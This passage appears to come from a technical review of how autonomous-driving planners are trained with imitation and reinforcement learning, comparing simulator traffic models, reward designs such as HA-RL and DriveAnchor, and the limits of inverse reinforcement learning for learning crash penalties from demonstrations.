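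The learned models gave scores and rankings much closer to each other's than to replay's. Their rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, and their scores for a planner differed by about 1 point or less on average. Replay scores differed from theirs by roughly 10 points, as much as the penalty for one step in a collision. Replay may have caused crashes that reactive traffic avoided, although models with the same design and training data could also share a bias.

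Changing how the simulated traffic behaves can reverse the ranking of driving policies. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned drivers. Only the vehicles most likely to interact with the car being tested react, while the rest follow their recorded paths. The table shows scores on the hard test set, Test14-hard.

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
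|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned corrections | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | Learned by imitation | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed builds on IDM, so it may have had an advantage among IDM cars. The new traffic could favor Diffusion-Planner in the same way, since both use diffusion models, but PlanTF doesn't use diffusion and gained even more. None of these planners combines imitation with collision penalties, but the reversal is a reason to be careful with hybrid planners' results in IDM traffic, including DriveRL's high nuPlan scores.

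### Realistic images with replayed traffic

A policy that drives from camera images needs new images whenever it leaves the recorded path. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim reconstructs a recorded street in 3D, usually as many small colored blobs called Gaussian splats. At every step, the simulator places virtual cameras at the car's current position and renders the images they would capture (*OpenLongTail*, 2026).

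A simulator can render realistic images and still have traffic that doesn't react. *Lao Siji* (2026), an entry in a public AlpaSim challenge, reports that the other road users in its track replay the log, so a car behind the policy's vehicle won't brake in response to the policy's actions.

Developers already train hybrid policies in this simulator. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another challenge entry, first trains a planner by imitation and freezes it, then uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train a small set of added parameters. The reward favors progress along the route and alignment with it, while a collision or leaving the road subtracts 1 point and ends the drive.

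NVIDIA suggests a simple starting reward for such training, with +1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road and a small penalty for distance from the human's path. If a complete drive earns 1 point for progress and a drive that crashes earns none, the expected reward from progress and collisions falls to zero at a collision risk of about 9%.

Reconstructed scenes break down when the car moves too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the views from there. Generative world models fill in these missing views. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that can replace AlpaSim's usual renderer. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a model that generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo's engineers can change how other road users behave, or replay a scene to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

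### A speed error that planned trajectories hide

In *Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues at Toyota and the University of North Texas show how a reward can miss an error that only matters when the car carries out its plans. They adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle and city using a single 51-minute human drive covering 13.2 kilometers, with separate streets for training and testing.

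The planner plans several seconds of movement, but the car carries out only about the first half-second before planning again. After imitation on the local recordings, the first part of each plan was 0.64 meters a second faster than the car's current speed. Reinforcement learning that scored whole planned trajectories did not reduce this offset, which was then 0.70 meters a second. If nothing in the scene corrected it, seven successive plans would add about 5 meters a second in under four seconds.

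When the team made the first part of recorded human trajectories 1 meter per second faster, the error barely affected the reward, changing the average score by less than 0.001.

Their alternative, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning (HA-RL), scores the drive that results from carrying out one short segment after another. The recorded camera images stay the same, but the planner receives the speed and motion that its own plans have produced. The reward is

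R = R_exec × (0.5 + 0.5 R_hum).

R_exec scores the executed drive for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. R_hum is 1 if the first segment is safe and its change in speed is no more than 1 meter per second outside the human range. It falls to 0 as that difference grows to 2 meters per second. A drive that scores well but changes speed far outside the human range keeps only half its reward.

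The table compares HA-RL with the other training stages. "Generated images" means reinforcement learning in which a world model also redraws the camera view as the car moves.

| Training | Score for planned trajectories | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for planned trajectories | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
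| Imitation, then generated images | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then HA-RL | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Rewarding planned trajectories produced the best score on paper but the worst driving. HA-RL nearly eliminated the speed offset, leaving −0.07 meters per second. Most of the improvement came from scoring executed drives, which raised success to 94.4% even without the human term. Imitation was still necessary. When the team applied HA-RL directly to the released planner, success reached only 84.8%, and the car stalled in 14.1% of events.

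The 95.2% comes entirely from simulation. The test consisted of 90 four-second events, half chosen because the released planner had failed on them in open loop. A world model generated the front-camera images, and all other traffic replayed its recorded movements. HA-RL succeeded in about 12 more events than the released planner, but only about two more than the planner trained with generated images.

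HA-RL's advantage was also much smaller on public data. In 180 simulated events from NAVSIM, it succeeded in 90.9%, compared with 89.6% for the policy trained with rewards on planned trajectories and 88.3% for imitation. Rewarding planned trajectories therefore doesn't always make closed-loop driving worse.

The study's work on a physical vehicle concerns perception. Zhu and colleagues adapted object detectors to three real camera setups and measured their accuracy on recorded data. One component of the adapted detector runs in the vehicle's software, but the study reports no road test of the HA-RL planner.

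### DriveAnchor's 215 extra passes

*DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the delivery company Meituan that was evaluated in a large simulated test and deployed on roads. The planner learns to turn recorded trajectories into plans for the current scene, then trains further with a collision reward while keeping its imitation loss. The reward is higher the later a planned trajectory first hits a static obstacle or road edge, and highest if it never does.

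Reward training cut the share of proposed trajectories that hit a static object within the first four seconds from 27.22% to 2.94%. But the number of closed-loop test cases the complete planner passed rose only from 9,441 to 9,656 out of 21,082, or from 44.8% to 45.8%. The planner passed 969 cases that it had previously failed, but failed 754 that it had previously passed.

The gain is probably small partly because a separate selector already rejects many unsafe proposals before the car carries them out. The reward also ignores moving road users. The largest gain, 161 net passes, came when the car had to nudge around an obstacle, as it would to pass a double-parked van, while turns at intersections gained only 8.

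Yan and colleagues don't specify whether the other vehicles react in these internal cases. They report separate nuPlan tests with about 100 scenes per setting. On Test14-hard, reward training raised the score by 2.9 points with replayed traffic but only 0.9 with reactive IDM cars. On the ordinary set, Val14, it lowered the score by 1.8 points with replayed traffic and 0.2 with reactive cars.

The company has deployed the system on thousands of vehicles, which have driven millions of kilometers. This shows that the planner can operate on public roads, but not how much the collision reward contributes. The production version also checks each proposal for collisions and switches to a rule-based planner if none is acceptable. Yan and colleagues report no comparison of road crashes before and after reward training.

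### What Waymo says it does now

Waymo, whose researchers developed BC-SAC, now describes a much larger training system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) says its driving model trains in simulation using reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties for its actions. A learned model called the Critic evaluates the driving, but it has a different job from the critic in SAC.

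The Critic also flags poor driving in recordings from Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those events and trains on them. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles autonomously than manually, so its policies can learn from corrected versions of their own driving as well as from people.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues that replaying recorded traffic is insufficient because the other vehicles don't respond to what the car does. The company says the traffic in its closed-loop simulations reacts to the car's swerving and braking.

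On the road, a separate AI-based validation layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and it can block a plan that risks a collision. An unsafe proposal therefore doesn't necessarily lead to unsafe driving.

In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. These figures come from the company and cover its whole service. The cars combine cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps, and a validation layer can stop mistakes that remain after training. Waymo also tests changes in simulation and reviews their safety before deployment.

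The December account mentions reinforcement learning but not BC-SAC. Even if Waymo were using some version of BC-SAC, the crash record wouldn't be enough to measure its effect. Measuring it would require comparing cars that drove in similar conditions and differed only in how Waymo had trained their policies, and the account includes no such comparison.

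## Can a reward learned only from demonstrations be trusted to avoid crashes?

A reward learned only from good human driving may well lead a policy to avoid crashes, but the recordings can't guarantee it. They show that drivers avoid crashes, but not how much worse a crash is than, say, arriving a minute late. Inverse reinforcement learning has to infer that difference from the demonstrations, whereas BC-SAC's designers specified it with hand-written penalties.

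The argument against relying on such a reward has three premises:

1. Good demonstrations contain almost no crashes.
2. Many reward functions therefore fit the demonstrations equally well, yet differ on how bad a crash is.
3. A policy trained to maximize the reward may reach states where that difference decides what it does.

The first claim is hardly in doubt, since Waymo's replayed human drives had collisions in only 0.05% of segments. The second and third claims need more support, and the third holds only under certain conditions.

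### Many rewards fit the same driving

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behavior optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is 0 for everything, so crashing is as good as any other behavior. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another reward that always fits, which gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other. It gives the same penalty for clipping a double-parked van as for leaving the van 10 centimeters more room than the expert did.

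Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom remains even if an observer knows the driver's exact probability of taking every action. They assume that the driver maximizes reward plus an entropy term with weight λ. Every reward that fits then has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states and v can be any function of the state. Suppose a street has 1,000 states with five possible actions in each. That makes 5,000 rewards to determine. The driver's probabilities supply only 4,000 independent numbers, because the five in each state add up to 1, so 1,000 numbers remain free.

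Because of this freedom, the penalty for a crash can come at different times. One reward might subtract 6 points at the moment of contact, while another might subtract nothing then and spread an equivalent penalty over the time the damaged car blocks the road. Both lead to the same driving on the original street. But some simulators remove a car as soon as it collides, and there the second reward would not penalize the crash at all.

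The logarithm causes a separate problem because it falls without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. For actions drivers almost never take, a tiny uncertainty about the probability becomes a huge uncertainty about the reward.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve this. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove which rewards still fit when the data are unlimited. If the expert always acts optimally, the reward in states the expert never visits can take almost any value that doesn't make entering them attractive. That keeps a perfect driver away from the van, but it doesn't determine which of two collisions is worse when one is unavoidable.

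Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same driver in sufficiently different environments. Recordings from several cities might provide some of that variety. But the proof requires knowing the driver's probability of taking each action, including actions that nobody takes.

### A thousand passes without a scrape

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that drivers choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward), so they choose better options more often. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 passes of the van, each treated as a single choice among three options.

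| Type of pass | Times recorded | Reward relative to a wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 900 | 0 |
| Narrow | 100 | −2.2 |
| Clips the van | 0 | −5.7 or lower |

The narrow pass gets a reward of ln(100/900), or −2.2. The reward for clipping the van can only be bounded, because none of the 1,000 passes included a clip. If drivers clipped the van 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no clips in 1,000 passes would be about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the probability of clipping is at most 0.3%, and its reward is at most ln(0.003/0.9), or −5.7.

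The recordings don't set a lower limit on the reward. A reward of −20 predicts about one clip in 540 million passes, and a reward of −1,000 predicts practically none, so we can't use the recordings to tell the two rewards apart.

Collecting more data helps very slowly, because ten times as many crash-free passes lower the bound by only 2.3 points. If all 6.4 million segments in Waymo's training set showed a crash-free pass of this van, the bound would be −14.5. But if arriving is worth 1 point, a reward that breaks even at a sober teenager's crash rate needs a penalty of about 75,000 points, which no feasible number of crash-free passes could establish.

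None of the 1,000 drivers hit a pedestrian either, so the same bound of −5.7 applies. The counts therefore don't show that hitting a pedestrian is worse than scraping a van.

A policy that maximizes the learned reward alone will always pass wide, whatever the exact score for clipping the van. Suppose the operator adds a bonus for saving time, and the tight line that clips the van earns 6 points more than the other two. The recordings are consistent with a clipping score of either −5.7 or −20. At −5.7, the total for clipping is 0.3 and it becomes the best option. At −20, the total is −14 and the car still passes wide.

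In practice the reward is usually a neural network, which scores clipping an object by extrapolating from the demonstrated passes. Suppose a wide pass leaves 1 meter and a narrow one 70 centimeters. A straight line through their two scores gives −7.3 at contact. A curve based on one divided by the distance also fits both scores, but it gives −46 at 10 centimeters and falls without limit as the gap closes. Which of these the network resembles depends mostly on its design and training. Either could work well enough here, but neither accounts for the speed of the impact or what the car hits.

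### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only to find the best policy in the environment where the expert drove. A car that keeps to a good driver's line doesn't hit the van, so it never receives the reward assigned to that collision.

Driving policies seldom meet that condition. They make small errors that take them off the human driver's path, developers add reward terms for progress or comfort, and the simulator's physics differ from those of real roads. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a change in an action's outcome can by itself remove any guarantee.

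Suppose that on a dry road, drivers touch the van in one narrow pass out of ten, and the expected reward for a narrow pass is −1. On a wet road, the car touches the van in half of its narrow passes. All three rewards below fit the dry-road driving.

| Reward for a miss | Reward for a touch | Expected reward, dry road | Expected reward, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
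| −2 | +8 | −1 | +3 |

The last reward makes a narrow pass attractive on a wet road because the pass often ends in contact there. Dry-road driving alone can't rule out that reward, though a sensible algorithm would be unlikely to settle on it. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as a contact penalty does.

Learning a reward only from expert recordings, without a simulator, has another limit. In a section titled "A Bitter Lesson", Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, any reward guaranteed to fit the recordings must score that action at least as high as every alternative. Such a reward is close to behavior cloning and has the same weaknesses. This limit doesn't apply when the developer knows where the other actions lead, and driving developers usually do, at least approximately, because they have a simulator.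 However, while the simulator shows whether the car touches the van, it doesn't measure how bad that is.

### What MGAIL's crashes show

Of the policies Waymo tested, MGAIL comes closest to one trained on a reward learned only from demonstrations. It clipped more objects than BC-SAC, which Lu and colleagues suspect was because it had no collision penalty, but it did slightly better in ordinary driving. A policy can evidently learn a good deal of safe behavior from a training signal learned from human driving.

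The clipping is also weaker evidence for the identifiability argument than it looks. For each state s, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(s) = h(s) / (h(s) + p(s)),

where h and p are the frequencies with which the human drivers and the policy visit that state. If humans never touch the van and the policy sometimes does, D is 0 at contact, and the policy's loss, −log D, has no upper limit. A perfect discriminator would therefore penalize clipping very heavily.

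A real discriminator has to learn the boundary between a near miss and a collision from limited data. Suppose it outputs 0.40 when the car passes 3 centimeters from the van and 0.35 when the car touches it. The losses are then 0.92 and 1.05, so the policy is penalized only slightly more for contact than for a near miss. This kind of imprecision may well be why MGAIL clips other vehicles. If so, the problem would be one of extrapolation, and better data or a better network could reduce it.

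The discriminator's output also changes as the policy improves. Suppose 0.1% of the states human drivers visit are within 30 centimeters of a parked vehicle, compared with 0.9% of the states the policy visits. D is then 0.1 in those states and the loss is 2.3. Once the policy visits them as rarely as humans do, D rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.7, even though the car is just as close to the parked vehicle. By the end of training, the discriminator mostly measures the remaining differences between that policy and human drivers. A developer who froze the discriminator, added a bonus for speed and trained a new policy on the combined reward would have little reason to expect safe driving.

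Inverse reinforcement learning aims to produce a reward that developers can reuse to train new policies. Waymo's experiment didn't include such a reward, so its results are suggestive but prove nothing about inverse reinforcement learning in general. A direct test would infer a reward from the recordings, freeze it, train new policies on it under changed conditions, and compare their crashes with those of policies trained on a hand-written collision penalty.

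### Adding takeovers and near misses

If the problem is that good demonstrations contain no failures, one remedy is to collect examples of failures. Yang and colleagues consider recordings of takeovers, near misses and recoveries more useful for refining a policy than ordinary recordings, because they show where the policy is weak.

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with an imitation policy that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator. A second driver, PDM-Lite, follows hand-written rules and has access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. It monitored the policy and took over for 2 seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed sharply from the policy's.

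Training used each takeover in two ways. The policy first learned to imitate what the expert did. It then trained on pairs of actions, with the expert's action as the preferred one and its own most probable action as the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( β log[ π(preferred) / π(rejected) ] − m ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and m are constants. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so nobody has to write a reward. The table shows the results of one round on Bench2Drive, whose driving score combines route completion with deductions for infractions.

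| Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitating takeovers | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Repeated rounds raised the score to 71.39 and the success rate to 40.83%. Liu and colleagues explain that imitating takeovers makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones. Ordinary demonstrations don't show which actions are bad, and adding that information evidently helps, though the final policy still fails on more than half the routes.

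Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, extend the idea to the second before each takeover. The expert hasn't acted yet, so there is no action to copy. Their policy, TakeVLA, describes its decisions in words before acting, so they gave it a written warning to learn instead, such as an instruction to stop now. This raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

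The team then added reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeover scenes. At each step, the reward subtracts the car's distance from the expert's path in meters, and a further 30 if the car overlaps another road user. The next table compares versions of this reward after one round.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
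| Distance from expert only | 87.22 | 68.81% | 7.54 s |
| Collision penalty only | 87.28 | 68.69% | 7.88 s |
| Both | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Even though the training data consisted of dangerous moments and an expert's response to them, reinforcement learning without the collision penalty reduced the safety margin, though the effect on the success rate was negligible. The margin here is time to collision, which is an average over all the road users the car is closing in on, not a count of crashes.

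Both studies used a rule-based program rather than human takeovers to identify dangerous situations because, as Liu and colleagues note, no public data set of human takeovers exists. The resulting data therefore reflect the definition of safety written into the program's rules, even where the training loss doesn't include one.

Human takeovers would avoid that, but they would still show only which action was better, not by how much. If 1,000 comparisons all favor braking over clipping the van, then under the maximum-entropy model clipping scores at least 5.8 points lower than braking, again with no lower limit on clipping's score.

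Questions about risk are more informative. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine how much better or worse each outcome is, apart from the choice of scale and zero point. If people consider a one-minute delay exactly as bad as a 1-in-10,000 risk of a scrape, the scrape is 10,000 times as bad as the delay. However, people may not answer questions about such small risks consistently.

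### Assuming the worst about what nobody did

Another remedy is to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell suggest picking the one that most clearly separates the observed behavior from the alternatives. In the van example, this would give clipping the lowest permitted score, but it would also lower the score of the harmless narrow pass. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a reward by least squares. Such rules produce a single reward but don't guarantee that it is the true one, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out about the common rules.

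Lazzati and colleagues developed PIRLO, an algorithm that sorts candidate rewards into three groups instead of choosing one: those that almost certainly fit the demonstrations, those that almost certainly don't, and those the data can't settle. It treats anything the data cover poorly with caution. They propose it as a sanity check on rewards from other algorithms, and they tried it on highway driving data. Such a check could reject a reward under which clipping scores higher than a wide pass, but it would give no basis for preferring a penalty of −1,000 to one of −20 when both fit.

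Their proofs cover problems with a small number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that estimating the full set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is inefficient when the number of states is large, as it is on any city street.

A blunter form of caution is to give a very low score, say −1,000, to any action that never appears in the recordings. The car won't clip the van. But an emergency swerve onto an empty sidewalk isn't in the recordings either, so it gets the same score as hitting a pedestrian. Limiting the low score to physical contact would solve this, but that amounts to writing a collision penalty.

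### Learning the reward from safety scores

*IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) also describes its reward as learned by inverse reinforcement learning, but the reward comes mostly from written rules. The team, led by Bosch researchers, generated many trajectories for scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, including unfinished plans and typical human maneuvers started from different positions, and scored each one with NAVSIM's rule-based simulator. They then trained a network to predict eight of the benchmark's component scores from camera images and the planned trajectory. The reward is the sum of these predicted scores, weighted as in the benchmark.

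Training a reward network on data that include trajectories labeled as bad directly addresses the lack of crashes in demonstrations. The network also needs little compute to produce rewards during policy training. But it can only learn how bad a collision is according to the benchmark's scores.

The team trained its imitation policy further with this reward and a behavior cloning term. All scores in the table are out of 100.

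| Policy | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 74.4 |
| With the learned reward | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 74.9 |

The overall score rose because the car made more progress, which outweighed the extra points it lost for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area. A learned reward can therefore contain plenty of information about crashes and still favor a policy that crashes more, as happens with badly balanced hand-written rewards.

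Demonstrations remained useful here too. When Jiang and colleagues cut the behavior cloning weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the overall score fell to 73.4, below that of the imitation policy they started with.

### What a written penalty leaves out

A written penalty, by contrast, explicitly discourages contact, but its designers must judge how large to make it, and it leaves out most of what makes driving acceptable to other people. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different goals, which was one of their reasons for learning from an expert.

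TakeVLA's penalty treats one step of contact as equivalent to being 30 meters from the expert's path. Waymo's traffic model worked best with a penalty of 2 meters. The two systems have different purposes, and their developers could test which value gave better results on a benchmark, but neither number is an estimate of how much harm a collision does.

BC-SAC's reward also leaves out courtesy. Suppose the car pulls out around the van and forces an oncoming driver to brake hard, but never comes within a meter of the other car. The reward is 0, the same as for waiting, so the policy has to learn to wait from the imitation term. Gao and colleagues similarly say that keeping TakeVLA close to the expert's path brings in qualities of good driving that are hard to write as a reward.

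Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of information about a reward reduces the ambiguity when each resolves something the other does not. Recordings and a written penalty complement each other similarly. In the van example, the 2.2-point preference for a wide pass comes from the recordings, and a designer has to set the score for clipping. The recordings can show that a proposed clipping score is too mild, if it is above −5.7, but never that it is too harsh.
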